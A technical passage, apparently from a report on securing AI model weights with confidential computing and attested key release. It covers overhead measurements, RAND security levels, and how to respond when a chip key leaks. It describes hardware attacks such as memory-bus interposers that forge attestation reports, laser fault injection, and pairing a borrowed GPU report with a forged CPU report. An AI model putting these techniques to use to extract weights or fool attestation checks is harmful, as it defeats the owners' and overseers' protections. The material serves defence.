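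TechRadar reports that important security details remain unpublished. The ones that would matter most to a model owner are where each TPU's identity key comes from, who certifies it, whether the model key goes to the AMD VM or to the TPU, and whether customers can verify the reports without relying on Google. At the time of TechRadar's report, Google's documentation still stated that customers couldn't attach TPUs to its Confidential VMs.

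Google hasn't said why it didn't use Axion, its own CPU. TechRadar points out that every configuration on Google's list of supported Confidential VMs uses AMD or Intel technology. AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres. A model owner there would depend on both Google's and AMD's keys, although neither company would operate the data centre.

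### A rack of 72 GPUs

A large model may need more GPUs than one server contains. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus across these chips and the NVLink network between the GPUs. It describes the system as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack.

NVIDIA designs both the Vera CPUs and the GPUs. The model owner therefore has fewer companies to vet, but a dishonest or compromised NVIDIA could undermine the evidence from both kinds of chip. The CPUs and GPUs still have separate secrets, and generating one chip's secret safely doesn't protect the other's.

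The rack also contains more identities to misuse. If a developer divided a model evenly among all 72 GPUs, a false GPU would receive at least 1/72 of the weights, and perhaps more if it could read its neighbours' memory. A false CPU could be worse if the broker sent it the complete model key. VentureBeat doesn't explain how the rack's chips authenticate one another or how many reports a remote party must check.

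NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale. The published measurements for the previous generation, Blackwell, are more informative.

### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA tested the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on its HGX B300 system with Intel confidential VMs, comparing confidential mode on and off at seven load levels, from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Asad and Grunseid tested several models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, also with Intel confidential VMs, and kept the disks and GPUs the same in each pair of runs. Their paper is separate from NVIDIA's work, but they work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential cloud services and so benefits from low overhead figures.

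| Test | Workload | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, B300 | Serving, 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA, B300 | Serving, 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Serving the same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Serving with patched software and full CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
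| Asad and Grunseid, one B200 | Serving with standard software in eager mode | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

NVIDIA summarises its results as up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 tests was 3.9 per cent. It also lists the time before the first token (a word or part of a word) among its measurements, but doesn't give the results in its table.

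The large difference on a single GPU comes mostly from how the CPU sends work. In eager mode, the CPU submits each small operation separately. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the command channel increased the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. With a CUDA graph, the CPU can record many operations once and then submit them together.

They tested this with an artificial program that needed about 181 submissions to produce each token. Confidential mode increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds in eager mode, but only from 2,500 to 2,589 with a graph. The extra time per submission explains about 60 per cent of the eager-mode increase (181 times 12.25 microseconds is about 2,200), so something else must also have slowed the program. The practical advice still holds because the graph removed nearly all of the slowdown.

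When several GPUs work together, encrypting the traffic between them becomes the main cause of slowdown. Training therefore slows more than well-configured serving, because its GPUs exchange data constantly. The calculations inside each GPU run at almost normal speed, and energy use doesn't rise.

To match the output of 100 unprotected accelerators, an operator would need about 103 with a 3 per cent loss, or 154 with a 35 per cent loss. Three extra accelerators are a small expense for most valuable models, but needing 54 might lead an operator to turn the protection off. Neither loss figure includes starting the VM and checking its reports, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once at startup and doesn't slow individual requests, but a scheme like WCM repeats the authorisation while the model runs.

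### Setting the protocol beside RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. A developer at each level should probably be able to stop a corresponding class of attacker. The last column below is an assessment of what key release with attestation contributes, not a rating by RAND.

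| Level | Attacker | Contribution of attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A copied file is useless without the model key |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A stolen storage password no longer yields the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A data-centre administrator can't simply read the VM's memory, but the developer's own staff remain a risk |
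| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Attackers need a firmware flaw, a copied chip key or another way in |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Limited, since these attackers may open chips or corrupt their design and manufacture |

The protocol probably helps most at SL3, because it removes access that data-centre staff would otherwise have as part of their jobs. Where the chip's secrets came from matters more at SL4, because an intelligence agency can break into a factory and wait years to use what it copied.

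RAND's levels apply to a developer's whole operation, so using confidential VMs alone doesn't place a company at any level. RAND recommends confidential computing alongside measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. A thief who can copy the original weights from the developer's training cluster doesn't need the model key.

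## Responding when a key is extracted or misused

Once someone has extracted a chip's private key from a working machine, a key broker can't distinguish signatures made with the copy from the chip's own, even if the key was generated on the chip.

### What TEE.fail showed

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the server CPUs that run confidential VMs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they connected a probe, called an interposer, to a server's memory modules and recorded the encrypted data passing between them and the CPU. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000.

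These CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This is a weakness because an observer who can't decrypt the data directly can still recognise when a value returns. The researchers watched an Intel server sign a single report and from that recovered the key that certifies the server's attestation keys. They could then certify attestation keys of their own and sign any report they wanted.

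Intel's attestation system rated the server "UpToDate", so a broker that required the latest firmware would still have accepted the forged reports. The attack defeats both of Intel's protection schemes, TDX for whole virtual machines and SGX for smaller programs.

AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, was also vulnerable. On a recent AMD server, the researchers recovered signing keys from a program running inside a confidential VM, but they don't report extracting the CPU's own attestation key. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's schemes hold their attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it.

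Another of their experiments more closely resembles the theft of a model key. Secret, a blockchain network, shares one master key among all the computers that validate its transactions. The researchers extracted a private key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key, without forging a report. A thief with access to one server's memory might similarly take a model key while the confidential VM is using it. Revoking the server's identity afterwards wouldn't help, because the thief never used that identity.

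### A stolen CPU key and a borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running GPU work with no protection. They used a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, together with a forged report from the CPU's side. They didn't extract a key from any NVIDIA chip, so the origin of the GPU's root secret made no difference.

The leaked CPU key let the researchers claim that approved software was running in a protected VM. Separately, the GPU's report was valid, but nothing tied it to the machine that would do the work.

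Solving either problem leaves the other. If the broker requires proof that the GPU and the VM belong together, a thief with a CPU key can connect a real GPU to his own unprotected machine and produce that proof. If the CPU's key is safe but the reports aren't tied together, the broker must rely on the software in the VM to ensure the report comes from the right GPU.

Employees of Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a standard format for the combined result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) covers Intel confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. An optional field records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A broker should refuse to release a key unless this field is present and "true".

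The draft assumes that the hardware stays the same after the check, and that the operator's system blocks anyone from adding a GPU later. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A large model split across several GPUs often depends on those links, so a developer serving such a model would need further guarantees.

### The vendors' replies and later attacks

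Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the method applies to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD responded the same day in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

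Both companies had published these limits before the attack, but they give little reassurance to a model owner whose accelerators are in someone else's data centre.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs with an update. After earlier interposer attacks, Intel had pointed customers to an integrity mode in some newer Xeons. That mode gives extra protection against attackers who redirect memory addresses, but it probably wouldn't stop TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic.

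Vendors sometimes mitigate attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and could let someone run their own code on the CPU's security processor. AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but released firmware mitigations in December 2025 for chips including its EPYC 7003 and 8004 series.

The attacks have since become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, purpose-built interposer that makes some memory writes disappear. The CPU then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption keeps data secret but doesn't show whether it is fresh. On Intel TDX, the attack put a confidential VM into debug mode and forged attestation reports.

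The DDRop device takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier interposers for this type of memory had to slow it down, which made them easier to notice. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts the device's cost at under $200 and reports that a simple software patch isn't feasible. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access, both of which a data-centre operator has. The effect on AMD's system is more limited. Intel and AMD again said the attack falls outside their threat models.

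Locked doors and cameras are also not enough on their own. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor (the program that manages a server's virtual machines) read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports.

### Reading secrets out of the silicon

An interposer can't reach a root secret that stays inside the chip. To extract the secret, an attacker might open the package and photograph the fuses, watch the secret as it moves through the circuits, or disturb the chip until a protection fails. The best recent examples of these attacks involve chips simpler than AI accelerators.

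Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* (2026) describes how the security team Ledger Donjon attacked a cheap microcontroller. The chip has secure boot, a way to disable debugging permanently, and sensors that detect voltage glitches. The team opened the chip from the back, used a laser to turn debugging on again, and read a 128-bit secret that the maker had hidden as a challenge.

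An accelerator is much more complicated and may have better defences. The attack is still a warning for anyone who relies on a permanently closed debug port, because the fuse setting may pass through an ordinary register that a laser can change. In a Caliptra chip, an auditor should check whether such a fault could open the port without first triggering the usual erasure of secrets.

Optical probing can also reveal data that is encrypted in storage but decrypted inside the chip. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) describes such an attack on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. A researcher recovered decrypted configuration data by observing the back of the silicon as the data moved through the chip. A PUF wouldn't necessarily protect a root secret from this kind of attack, since the chip also has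 to move the regenerated value through its circuits.

AMD believes that related chips have the same weakness in principle, but says that such access is outside the chips' threat model. It advises customers to keep systems closed and, where the risk is higher, to consider tamper-responsive enclosures or potting (encasing the electronics in resin).

Physical attacks have also extracted keys from server CPUs. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, researchers at TU Berlin used voltage glitches in 2021 to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC chips. In 2025, when researchers reported extending the technique to a newer desktop processor, AMD again said the attack was out of scope.

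### Packages that detect tampering

AMD is preparing chips with some protection against these attacks. Its Versal TR devices will have a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, bonded to the back of the main one. TechRadar reports that this layer covers the whole back, monitors for physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if somebody tampers with it or removes it. The chips will also have an additional glitch detector.

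Independent laboratories can't test AMD's claims until samples arrive, which is expected in the second half of 2027. AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection applies only to specified attacks. Stopping the chip from starting doesn't protect a secret that someone can photograph while the power is off. A buyer should ask whether the chip erases its keys and whether the sensors work without power.

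These are adaptive chips for customers in areas such as defence, finance and data-centre networking, and the announcement doesn't change what AMD promises for its EPYC server CPUs. ServeTheHome reports that AMD also presented a threat model for another family, Versal Premium Gen 2, at the Hot Chips conference in 2026. The threat model includes tapped memory connections and substituted devices. The memory protection uses rolling counters, which can help a chip detect the kind of stale data that DDRop exploited.

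Server CPUs lack such protection partly because of memory size. Chuang and colleagues note that an earlier version of SGX avoided deterministic encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel changed the design to support a terabyte, which large AI workloads are much more likely to need.

### Accepting only known machines

An attacker who wants to forge reports can buy a server and extract its key at home. A broker that accepts any genuine CPU would accept the forged reports, so Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific CPUs in places known to be secure. Intel similarly says that, during attestation, owners can identify the platforms they control.

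In Sakurai's TEE Anchor scheme, the organisation that runs a server reads the CPU's unique identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker, then signs that identifier with its own certificate authority. The broker checks the attestation report as usual and compares the report's identifier with the one the organisation signed. If an attacker steals a key from a machine whose identifier the organisation hasn't signed, reports signed with that key fail the comparison, even if they are otherwise convincing, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier.

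The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests with Intel's TDX. It doesn't need updating when new firmware changes the attestation keys, because the CPU's identifier stays the same. The organisation can also remove a compromised machine immediately, without waiting for the chip maker to investigate and revoke its certificate.

The alternatives differ mainly in who controls the list:

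- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let owners sign machine identifiers, but only for Intel's schemes.
- AMD can give a cloud company's servers a special attestation key. AMD derives it from a seed that it keeps for that company, so a secret again exists outside the chips.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of machines and locations, and its members must approve additions by majority vote.

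Sakurai, whose employer publishes TEE Anchor, favours the scheme because one organisation can adopt it alone and cheaply. That is an advantage for a company running its own servers. A customer renting servers may prefer the shared registry, since a dishonest cloud company could put a vulnerable machine on its own list.

TEE Anchor doesn't protect against someone extracting a key from a listed machine. Sakurai leaves that to the organisation's physical security. TEE Anchor also identifies only the CPU, so the broker should list the accelerators too and record which server each belongs in, to stop borrowed GPU reports.

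### How much each loss affects

| Key lost | Chips affected | What the maker or owner can renew | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | One | The key, by changing the measured firmware, if the secret beneath it is safe | Any broker that still accepts the old firmware |
| One root secret | One | The owner identity key, if the chip has room for new randomness | The factory identity, for the life of the chip |
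| A class-wide obfuscation key | Every chip of that class, but the thief also needs each chip's fuse value | Nothing in existing chips; a new design can use a different key | One layer of protection on every existing chip |
| A firmware signing key | Every chip that accepts firmware signed with it | The key, if the chips can disable it and already trust another | Any chip that can't switch |
| A provisioning CA key | No chip's own secrets, but every chip that the CA certified becomes suspect | The CA and the chips' certificates | Any broker that still trusts the old CA |
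| A model key | None | The key, for files encrypted from now on | Every copy of the weights encrypted under the old key |

If a CA key is stolen, the chips can keep their identity keys, and the manufacturer can certify them again under a new CA. The manufacturer can't simply accept requests over the network, because a thief with a false device could send one too. It needs production records from before the theft, or somebody has to test each chip in person.

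A stolen firmware signing key can affect far more chips than a stolen root secret. It doesn't by itself give the thief the weights, because the broker should still reject the altered firmware's measurements unless the thief can also change the approved list.

### Signs that a key has been copied

The clearest sign of extraction or misuse is that requests for a model key come from two places at once under the same identity. A request is also suspicious if it comes from a distant country or arrives while the operator's records show that the server was off. The broker should keep enough history, including CPU and GPU identifiers, to detect all of these.

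Location checks are easy to evade. A thief can send requests through a computer in the right city, and a dishonest operator is already in the right building. Timing the reply doesn't solve this, because an ordinary computer may sign faster than the chip it is imitating. Sakurai cites a measurement of about 550 milliseconds for one type of security chip to produce a signed report. If a laptop with the copied key could sign in one millisecond, that would leave 549 milliseconds for the messages to travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the laptop could be anywhere on Earth and still answer in time.

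A careful thief may need only one request. If he makes it while the real chip is idle, the log will contain a single ordinary-looking entry. The operator can search for such entries by checking that every release matches a server start in its own records, which a separate team should keep.

### From the alarm to the replacement

The order of the response matters because the broker can release keys faster than anyone can investigate.

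1. **Stop releases.** The broker blocks the suspect identity and the CPU or GPU paired with it, and refuses to renew any session that they have open. Staff copy the logs before restarting anything.
2. **Revoke.** The company removes the machine from its own list and asks the chip maker to revoke the certificate. Every other broker that might accept the machine must then fetch the new revocation status, since a saved "good" result could let the thief continue.
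3. **Update the firmware and derive new keys.** This helps if the thief has only an attestation key. The broker has to reject the old firmware at the same time, because the stolen key can still sign reports for it. If the thief has the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys, he can calculate the new one too.
4. **Encrypt the weights again.** The developer makes a new model key and releases it only to machines that it has cleared. At one gigabyte per second, encrypting a 400-gigabyte file takes about seven minutes, so there is little reason to delay.
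5. **Replace the hardware.** A leaked root secret means buying a new chip, unless the company can give the old one a new owner identity or keep it for work that doesn't depend on attestation.

If the company can't tell which key leaked, it should assume the thief took the most damaging key he could have reached. It also has to close the route he used, because new keys on a server with an interposer still attached will probably leak in the same way.

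Neither revocation nor a new model key can recall weights that the thief has already copied. Encrypting the weights again helps against someone who has the old key but hasn't obtained the encrypted file. It also protects later versions of the model, as long as the developer doesn't encrypt them under the old key.

### One leaked identity among 10,000 accelerators

The value of an allowlist and a limit on simultaneous use depends on what a thief does after copying a chip's identity. Suppose a company has 10,000 accelerators of a type that has sold a million units. A thief has copied the identity of one of the company's accelerators, along with whatever he needs from the CPU's side. The real chip is in use 90 per cent of the time. The thief can't see its schedule, so he requests the model key at a random moment.

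With the limit, the broker allows each identity one session at a time, and refuses a second request and raises an alarm.

| Broker's rules | Chance that the thief's first request succeeds | Identities it would still accept after blocking number 6,204 |
|---|---|---|
| Any genuine chip, no limit | 100% | 999,999 |
| Allowlist only | 100% | 9,999 |
| Limit only | 10% | 999,999 |
| Allowlist and limit | 10% | 9,999 |

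The allowlist doesn't stop the first request, because number 6,204 is on it, but it makes a second attempt harder. The thief has to get another key from the company's own machines, when he could otherwise have bought one of the 990,000 chips outside the fleet and extracted its key at leisure.

The limit gives the company a 90 per cent chance of catching the first attempt before releasing anything. In the remaining cases, the alarm comes when the real chip next tries to start a session while its identity is already in use. The broker can't tell which of the two is the copy, so it should stop both. By then the thief has the model key and can read the weights if he also has the encrypted file.

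These odds apply to an outsider. A dishonest operator can guarantee success by waiting until the real chip is idle or by switching it off. The limit would then help only if the operator used the real chip again while the false session was still open.

False alarms are likely as well. If one accelerator in a thousand crashes each day and asks for the key again before its old session has expired, the broker will report ten apparent duplicates a day. Staff may start to dismiss alarms if so many are harmless, so the broker should automatically check each one against the server's restart log. Blocking a whole server of eight accelerators during an investigation removes only 0.08 per cent of this company's capacity, so the company can do it whenever the records don't match.
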